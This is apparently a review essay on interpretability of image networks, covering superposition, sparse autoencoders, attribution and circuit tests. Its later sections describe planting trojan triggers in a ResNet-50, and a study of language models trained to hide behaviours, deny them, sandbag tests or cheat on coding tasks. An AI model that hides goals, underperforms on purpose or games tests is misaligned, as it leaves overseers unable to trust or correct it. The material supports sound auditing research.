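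Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a weight multiplies an activation regardless of what caused it. Suppose neuron 55, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts, has a weight of 0.4 on a later neuron that also has several meanings. The weight might be there because cat faces are evidence for one of those meanings, or because car fronts are evidence for another, and the other pairings might be side effects. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight applies to all 25 pairings.

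Two consecutive layers suggest how a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its area and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable car detector, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so a failure to tell them apart doesn't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets the network save neurons for more important tasks.

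An invented example shows how this can work. Neuron P responds to dogs with long snouts and neuron Q to fluffy dogs, and a car activates both. Two later neurons then read the features back, one by computing ReLU(P + Q − 5) and the other by computing ReLU(P − Q):

| Photograph | P | Q | Car reader | Long-snout reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a long snout | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fluffy dog | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
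| Car | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both dogs | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Two neurons store three features, and the later neurons recover them correctly from the first three photographs but respond to the photograph with both dogs as if it showed a car. Superposition therefore works best when the features that share neurons rarely appear together, the condition Olah and colleagues state for cars and dogs. Larger layers have more room for superposition because, although a space with n axes has only n directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

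### Neurons or directions

Superposition implies that some features are directions in activation space, not single neurons. Researchers had already disagreed about whether single neurons are special.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared individual neurons with random directions, which are combinations of neurons with random weights. For each, they picked out the held-out images that activated it most, using handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron. For example, one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole. But they judged a few rows of images by eye and didn't count how often each kind of direction looked meaningful.

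*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured a layer's interpretability by counting the different concepts that its units detect. It assembled images labeled for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, it compared the places with the highest 0.5% of activations with the places where each concept appeared. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the area that either covers. If a unit's most active places cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 300 and 50 are in both, the score is 50/350, or 0.14. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04.

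Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so each new unit mixed the 256 old ones. Undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The rotated units detected 80% fewer concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller drops than full ones. This network was trained to classify scenes, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

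The count is better evidence than the rows of images, though the test is lenient. Two areas of equal size pass if they share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks is stable under other thresholds. A unit also scores badly if it detects something that nobody labelled. The experiment establishes that neurons match nameable concepts more often than random directions do, and *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience. The experiment doesn't show that neurons are better than the best directions, because a random rotation is unlikely to find those.

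A ReLU gives neurons some special status because it acts on each neuron separately, not on mixtures of them. *Probing the Probes* cites later work in which this status depends on the architecture.

### Whether readable neurons matter more

Even where a neuron has a clear meaning, the network may not depend on it much. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested this with class selectivity, a measure of how much more strongly a unit responds to the class that activates it most than to the others. Removing selective units did about as much damage as removing unselective ones. In ConvNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

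Overall accuracy can hide what a unit does, however. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one ImageNet class by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points, because there are 1,000 classes.

Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by training networks with an added term that raised or lowered class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the result as showing that networks don't need to learn selective units and that learning them is sometimes harmful. Selectivity may still help training to get started, since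 *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it matters during the first passes through the training images.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a readable neuron is important. We can conclude less from them about readable neurons in general, because class selectivity is only one kind of readability. A curve detector is easy to describe, but curves appear in photographs of most classes, so its class selectivity is probably low.

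### Looking for directions with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most common method, the sparse autoencoder, works as follows:

1. Run the original network on many photographs and record the activations at sampled positions. Each record x has one number per channel.
2. Compute an activation for each of a large set of candidate features: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ). There are usually several times as many features as channels.
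3. Rebuild the record from the features: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i.
4. Adjust the weights, biases and directions to make |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first part punishes a poor copy, and the second punishes the use of many features at once.

In the example with dogs and cars, suppose the autoencoder has found the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the car's activations (3, 3) from the two dog directions, with feature activations that sum to 6, or from the third direction alone, with an activation of 4.24. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the third direction, which a researcher would then label "car". The autoencoder would also represent the photograph with both dogs, (4, 4), as a car, because 5.66 is less than 8. The method finds a sparse description of the activations,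 which is correct only if the features really are sparse.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as channels. One feature responds to brightness gradients, although earlier researchers couldn't classify the neuron most involved in it. Another neuron detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. It also split a neuron that responds to curves in two orientations into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton raised λ, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This fits the view that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

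The choice of neurons matters too. From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1's layers run filters of several sizes in parallel branches and join the results. Gorton first trained on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. After training on all of mixed3b, Gorton found that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch. Gorton presents the features as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how many are interpretable.

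*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moves on to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often waste capacity on dead features, which almost never activate. Bozoukov cites one trained on a language model, where only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. He therefore used a version that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features for each record, and he made the decoder use the encoder's weights.

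Bozoukov traced a small circuit between the new features by removing the activations most closely related to one feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fluffy fur and dog legs in mixed4d. This resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues described. But the evidence is a few examples, and the labels are imprecise. The paper describes the mixed4c feature as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the image in another.

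Some quantitative support comes from vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared circuits made of features with circuits made of neurons, and the feature circuits did better on every measure.

The features still leave part of the layer out. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained sparse autoencoders on a ConvNet that distinguishes healthy neurons from neurons with three Parkinson's mutations. With 4,096 features, they obtained:

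| Sparsity penalty λ | Features active at once | Variance left unexplained | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.52% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.88% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.23% |

The original network reached 90.31% accuracy. Park and colleagues used the autoencoder with λ = 3,200 for their interpretability analyses, so the features they describe as clean leave 72% of the layer's variance unexplained. The small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the missing variance wasn't needed to separate four classes. That variance might matter for other questions about the network, such as how it behaves on unusual images.

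Directions may not be the basic parts either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that scaling a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. The car reader in the example has an activation of 1 for (3, 3) and 0 for (1.5, 1.5), which lie in the same direction. A full description of a feature would therefore need to include its strength as well as its direction.

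### Sharing out the credit

Even with the right parts, it can be unclear how much each one contributed. Take two inputs, a and b, both with an activation of 1, and two ways of combining them:

ReLU(a + b − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) works like a logical AND, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) works like a logical OR, because it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

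The attribution method in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies each activation by its gradient. When a neuron computes AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both inputs are 1, both gradients are also 1, so each input gets a credit of 1 × 1 = 1. The credits sum to 2, but the output is only 1. The difference comes from the bias of −1, and the method has no rule for dividing it between the inputs.

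For the OR function, the ReLU's total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU is off, the gradients are 0 and neither input gets credit. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. Testing the inputs one at a time would therefore also suggest that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

The results also depend on the route by which the inputs rise from 0 to 1, a problem known as path dependence:

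| | AND function | OR function |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both inputs rise together | ½ each | ½ each |
| a rises first, then b | 0 to a, 1 to b | 1 to a, 0 to b |
| Output when one input disappears | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Output when one input returns after both were off | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Raising both inputs together is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. This method gives the same credits to the inputs of two functions that respond in opposite ways when one input is lost. A single number per input cannot show how a function responds to that loss.

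The same asymmetry appears when researchers test circuits in language models. They can corrupt one part of a normal run, or restore one part of a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises earlier findings that corrupting parts one at a time finds every component of an AND-like circuit but misses the parallel parts of an OR-like one, while restoring them one at a time does the reverse. Using both tests is therefore better than using either alone. Testing every pair of channels is harder, since layer mixed4e has 832 channels and so 345,696 pairs. Even that may not be enough, because a feature may have more than one backup.

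In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and his co-authors concede that existing attribution methods may be unreliable. They argue that path dependence clearly isn't a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they report that in their experience attribution between high-level features near the output was much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, and they believe path dependence isn't the dominant problem there. They also suggest that an interface could show users how much each attribution depends on the path.

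The argument about adjacent layers is correct for the total that a neuron computes before its ReLU. For the AND function, the total is made up of 1 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the bias, whatever the order. But the argument doesn't settle how to divide the activation that the next layer receives, because the ReLU comes in between. The measurements by Hamblin and colleagues give the appeal to experience some support, but only for totals. Both functions get credits of ½ and ½, so credits with the right total can still miss how a function works. To get clean maps over positions, Olah and his co-authors also had to replace the gradient of max pooling with one that shares credit among all the inputs in proportion to their activations.

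### What a circuit leaves out

An account of a circuit covers a few features and their strongest connections. The curve-detector account, for example, leaves out the smaller weights, which can add up. Suppose a neuron has five weights of 1 and 300 weights of 0.05, and every input has an activation of 2. The large weights contribute 10 and the small ones 30. If half of the small weights are negative instead, they cancel and contribute nothing. The large weights alone don't show which is the case.

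Olah and colleagues also left out the ReLU between the two filters they multiplied together to get the curve detectors' weights. Suppose a neuron between the two filters computes ReLU(a − b) and passes its result on with a weight of 1. The combined weights are 1 for a and −1 for b, so b seems to inhibit the later neuron. If a = 0 and b = 4, the combined weights give a contribution of −4, but the true contribution is 0. Through this neuron, b can only cancel a, not evidence from elsewhere. An account of how curve detectors inhibit each other may therefore overstate the inhibition, and only a test on the full network can show by how much.

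Researchers who extract circuits automatically use two main tests. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit does the job alone, and completeness measures whether the job fails without it. One common way to score faithfulness is:

(score of the circuit − score with nothing left) / (score of the full network − score with nothing left)

If the full network gives a logit of 10, the empty one 2 and the circuit 8, the faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. A circuit that omits inhibiting parts might give a logit of 12 and score 1.25, so a score above 1 can mean that the circuit is missing parts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that both tests measure only the final output and don't ensure that the circuit reflects the network's internal computation, so it adds a separate test of causality.

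Recent work on image networks has made these tests stricter. Kwon and colleagues remove all the neurons in a circuit and compare the effect on the logits with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons, to check that the damage isn't just a result of removing many neurons. Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test the connections between parts of a vision transformer instead of individual neurons. They corrupt each photograph by cutting out the object that identifies the class and filling the gap. They then run the network on the corrupted photograph but restore the original signals along the circuit's connections. If the network recovers the class, those connections are enough to carry the information about it.

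The results of all such tests depend on what replaces the removed parts of the network. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models trained with mostly zero weights, defends using averages, arguing that an unnatural state usually harms performance and so is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The paper still describes its circuits as "by no means maximally faithful". They did much worse on part of causal scrubbing, a harder test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

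Redundancy is a separate difficulty. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, when researchers remove important attention heads from a language model, backup heads increase their contribution. The output may then hardly change, as with the OR function, even though the removed heads performed the computation in the intact network. *Selectivity considered harmful* also gives redundancy as a reason to distrust the results of removing single units from image networks.

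In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how a language model's learned features led to a particular answer. The graphs had separate error nodes for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A faithful circuit may still have rivals that are equally faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list nearly every candidate explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. More than one algorithm can do this:

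(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

A network with neurons for both algorithms would contain two different circuits, each of which gives every answer correctly alone.

Méloux and colleagues ran every part of the trained network as if it were a complete network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, which requires choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. A neuron with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs is an OR gate if the cutoff falls between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it falls between 1 and 2. Many descriptions contradict the rest of the circuit, but an average of about 536 per circuit were consistent with it.

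They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons whose states match its steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Two candidate algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways. When the team trained more networks and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

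The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. Adding a useless neuron to a perfect circuit may produce another perfect circuit, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Most importantly, two different algorithms passed the same strict test, so passing such a test doesn't prove that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

It is unclear how far this applies to InceptionV1. Wider networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. A classifier with 1,000 categories may have little spare capacity for duplicate mechanisms. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They present these experiments as toy cases, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale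 has to show why.

Whether having several explanations is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works reliably. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to know what the network computes needs to narrow the explanations down. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments, so they recommend combining several kinds of test and requiring an explanation to account for the parts it excludes.

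Studies of larger models have found a related instability, in which the circuit depends on how researchers look for it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes in the data or settings give vastly different circuits, and recommend that researchers routinely publish measures of stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping the examples that define a concept for equivalent ones can also change the circuit substantially.

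*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis, such as how to remove parts, how to measure success and how to word prompts. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 on its instability scale, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Discovered circuits are therefore more stable than random ones, but a single analysis gives little idea of how much another reasonable analyst's results would differ.

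The curve-detector account is less exposed to this problem than an automatically extracted circuit, because it rests on several kinds of evidence. They support different conclusions, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- Correlation shows that a unit or direction goes along with a feature in the images tested. It doesn't show that the unit responds to the feature itself or that later layers use it. *Probing the Probes* trained classifiers to find 148 concepts in a ResNet-50's activations, and they were right 81% of the time. Classifiers that learned only from images wrongly identified as containing the concept, with no true examples, still reached 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

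- Ablation shows that the output depended on the removed part, for the images tested and the replacement used. A comparison with random parts of the same size makes this more convincing. If nothing changes, the part may be idle, or a backup may have taken over, so a null result proves little until someone has removed the likely backups too.

- Weight editing shows that a connection does what the explanation claims, provided that the researcher predicted the effect before making the edit. Explanations that predicted something else are then wrong. Rival explanations that predicted the same effect remain possible, so the most useful edit is one on which they disagree.

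- Rebuilding shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, and that the researchers understood it well enough to write it down in full. The hand-set curve detectors achieved this for drawn curves. It doesn't show that the original network uses this algorithm, or only this one. To support that conclusion, researchers also need to edit the original weights and check that the network changes as the algorithm predicts.

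## Does looking inside find faults that testing misses?

The main practical argument for looking inside a network is that even an incomplete account of it can lead someone to a fault they would otherwise have missed. Two discoveries described earlier do little to support this argument, because neither required anyone to work out what a hidden unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues found the texture preference from behaviour alone, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tags with heatmaps. In three other well-known cases, researchers did look at hidden layers and then acted on what they saw. For each, we can ask whether a behavioural test could have found the same thing, and whether the researchers checked their interpretation.

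### Redesigning AlexNet's first layer

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to improve on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. To see what its channels responded to, they took a strong activation, set every other activation in the layer to zero, and worked backwards to the pixels. They reversed each pooling step by putting the value back where the maximum had been, then applied a ReLU and the transposed filters of the layer. The result shows which structures in a real photograph produced the activation, so the method is closer to a heatmap than to activation maximization.

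The pictures suggested two problems. The first-layer filters responded to very fine and very broad patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a layer samples an image too sparsely. AlexNet moved its first filters four pixels at a time. If a photograph has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter moving in steps of four reaches the same point in the pattern only every 20 pixels, so its activations look like stripes four times as wide. A filter that moves two pixels at a time samples each repeat at least twice, which is enough to preserve the true spacing.

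Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. Top-5 error on the validation photographs fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% for the new network. Some of this gain may have come from outside the first layer, because Zeiler and Fergus also restored connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's designers had left out when they split the network across two graphics cards. While trying out different layer sizes, they also found that widening those layers reduced the error to 16.0%.

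Behavioural testing could have found the same improvement without the pictures, by training several networks with different filter sizes and steps and keeping the one with the lowest error. But each training run took about 12 days on a single graphics card, and nobody could tell from AlexNet's error rate that the first layer was the place to start. The pictures probably saved a long search.

### A baseball on a grey whale

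Activation atlases provide a better example of a hidden fault. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. An algorithm placed similar activations close together on a flat map. The team divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image for each average. They also multiplied activations by gradients to estimate which labels each cell supported. Each image represents a combination of neurons that occurs on real photographs, so researchers do not have to choose which directions to visualize.

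The team then compared pairs of labels by sorting the images by which label they supported. One image that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. The team guessed that the network used one detector for both, so they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The top label changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". Another image, which favoured "wok" over "frying pan", contained something like noodles, and the team tested this by adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan. They suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

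The team tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs, with random noise patches as a control in case a patch works simply by covering up the original object. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five photographs, or about half when the team could choose the best corner and size. The team acknowledge that not every pair of labels yields such a patch, that they tested only one network, and that patches designed by gradient ascent work far more reliably.

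A tester could have found the baseball by pasting objects onto photographs of whales, but few people would think to try a baseball. Trying everything is possible in principle, but it would take a very large number of runs. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled 265,457 natural images to use as patches. Pasting each one onto 50 photographs of whales would take about 13 million runs, and each of the other 999 classes would need as many.

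Casper and colleagues found a faster way. Their program first generates artificial patches that push photographs towards the wrong label. It then looks for natural images that produce similar activations near the end of the network, tests the 300 closest and keeps the best ten. They knew of nine attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, including three from the atlas, and the program found working patches for all nine, mostly with features similar to those that people had found. The program needs the network's gradients and activations, so it isn't a purely behavioural test, but its users don't have to interpret a hidden layer.

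These faults are much easier to find between labels that the network already tends to confuse, and whales and sharks are probably such a pair. When Casper and colleagues tried to turn items of clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

### Written words that override objects

CLIP is a vision system trained on pairs of images and captions. Its developer, OpenAI, found neurons in it that respond to the same idea in several forms. One fires on a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another fires on piggy banks and on the text "$$$". Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank, and handwritten words on real objects often caused errors too. holo.mg's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes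 an example in which the model classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.

It isn't clear that looking at neurons came first. According to the contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked on two kinds of classifier built from CLIP. Anyone with a pen could try the iPod label attack after guessing that a model trained on captions might read. The dollar signs are harder to guess, so the neuron probably did suggest that test.

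OpenAI also reported neurons with offensive associations, including one that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A tester might not think to check for every such association, so a list of them is useful. But a neuron can respond to two things that the network as a whole can tell apart, as InceptionV1 does with cars and dogs, so someone would still need to test whether the network mislabels images.

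CLIP also had an ability that showed in its behaviour but not in its individual neurons. When OpenAI's researchers tried their own photographs, CLIP could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They searched for a "San Francisco" neuron and didn't find one. They think the information is in the activations as a direction or some more complex structure. If CLIP's knowledge of San Francisco had been a fault, a neuron-by-neuron inspection would have missed it.

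### Counting the searches that found nothing

These cases show that inspection can suggest a fault, but not how often it does. A team that spends a month looking at generated images and finds nothing has little to publish, so we can't tell from the published faults how many teams looked for one. Casper and colleagues write that researchers often promote interpretability tools as a way to understand how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, but that the tools have identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases.

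Some behavioural research has the same problem, since people who build special images and find no bias may not publish either. An ordinary test score avoids it by counting every photograph in the test set, including those the network got right. To calculate a similar score for inspection, researchers need networks whose faults they already know.

### A benchmark with planted faults

Casper and colleagues made such a network by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50. These faults, known as trojans, make a network give a chosen wrong label whenever a particular trigger appears. The team trained the network further on ImageNet with a small share of altered examples, using four triggers of each kind:

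| Kind of trigger | Example | How they planted it | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji turns anything into "bullfrog" | Pasted the patch into 1 in 3,000 photographs and changed the label | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin turns anything into "ice cream" | Redrew 1 in 3,000 photographs in the style and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes the label "cicada" | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 photographs, all of which already contained the object | 31–43% |

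Half of the patch and style triggers work only on images of one class. A green star, for example, makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The altered network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, which would give a tester very little idea of what was wrong.

The benchmark measured two families of tools in different ways:

| | Attribution | Feature synthesis |
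|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 16 | 9 |
| What the tools receive | Photographs that contain the trigger | The network and the wrong label, but no photograph chosen to show the trigger |
| Score | How well the heatmap matches the true position of the patch | Share of people who pick the right trigger from eight options |
| Baseline | An edge detector | Guessing, 12.5% |
| Result | Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline | No tool above 50% |

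The attribution tools included the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and occlusion. Their task was easy in one respect, because they were given photographs that already showed the fault, such as ones with smiley faces that the network classified as "bullfrog". A person who has those photographs has little need for a heatmap. Even so, most of the tools struggled to do better than an edge detector, and the five that beat it on average, including the plain gradient, did so only modestly.

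No person looked at these heatmaps, so this family has no human success rate to compare with the other family's. The score is also strict because it is a correlation over all the pixels. The patch covers 64 × 64 of the photograph's 224 × 224 pixels, and a heatmap that marked only a quarter of the patch would score about 0.48 out of 1, even though a person would notice the smiley at once. The result is good evidence that the maps are imprecise, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't help anyone.

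Each feature synthesis tool produced ten images per fault. The team showed them to 1,000 people, with 100 seeing each tool's images and another 100 seeing the images from all nine tools together. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that people shown the best tool's images identified the trigger 49% of the time. If those who didn't know the answer guessed among the eight options, about 42% knew it. People who saw the images from every tool scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool worked on the style triggers.

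Four of the nine tools were versions of feature visualization, and most of them did badly. The two that used the Fourier coordinates of the 2017 recipe showed no convincing success. Images generated for the ten hidden neurons that contributed most to the wrong label were less effective than images generated for the label itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network probably recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that the images for single neurons contain many unrelated features. The version that did well used a small network to produce images for the label.

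The other three leading tools build on research into adversarial attacks. Two adjust an image generator until the network mislabels photographs containing the generator's patches. The third is the program that reproduced the atlas's attacks, which also uses the network's activations to match artificial patches to natural images. All three are automated searches with access to the network's internals, so the benchmark supports using the internals for such searches more than it supports examining units one by one.

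Real faults may be harder to find than these. The tools were given the right label out of 1,000, people chose from options that included the right answer, and networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. The benchmark also had no group that looked only at the network's behaviour, so the scores show which tools are better, but not whether any of them is better than careful testing. A tester who sorted the network's mistakes and looked at the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" might well have noticed the forks.

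The 2024 competition used the same network and added four natural-object faults whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One was an improved patch generator, which also set a new record on the original benchmark. The other, TextCAVs, turned words into directions in the network's activation space, measured how strongly each direction affected the wrong label, and compared the results with those for an ordinary ImageNet network. This is a success for a method that works with hidden layers, but it relied on comparison with an ordinary version of the network, which an auditor may not have.

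An entry based on activation maximization found three of the four. Its designers had to change the usual objective, because maximizing the logit mostly brought out the class's normal features and hid the planted one. A feature visualization of a class can therefore look sensible even when the class has a serious fault. Style triggers were still very hard to find with these tools in 2024.

### Auditing language models

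Recent evidence also comes from language models, which, unlike convolutional networks, can answer questions in words. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. Another language model acted as the auditor and made ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by collecting the model's continuations of many pieces of raw text, without using its internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Five tools that use internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered the average by almost 4 points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

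Other studies are more favourable to internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which outputs alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors who used only outputs did better the more readily a model stated its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Internals should therefore help most with models that rarely mention their bias, but the tools in AuditBench did worst on those models. Part of the problem was the auditor, and a better one might get more from the same tools. In one model that cheated on programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.
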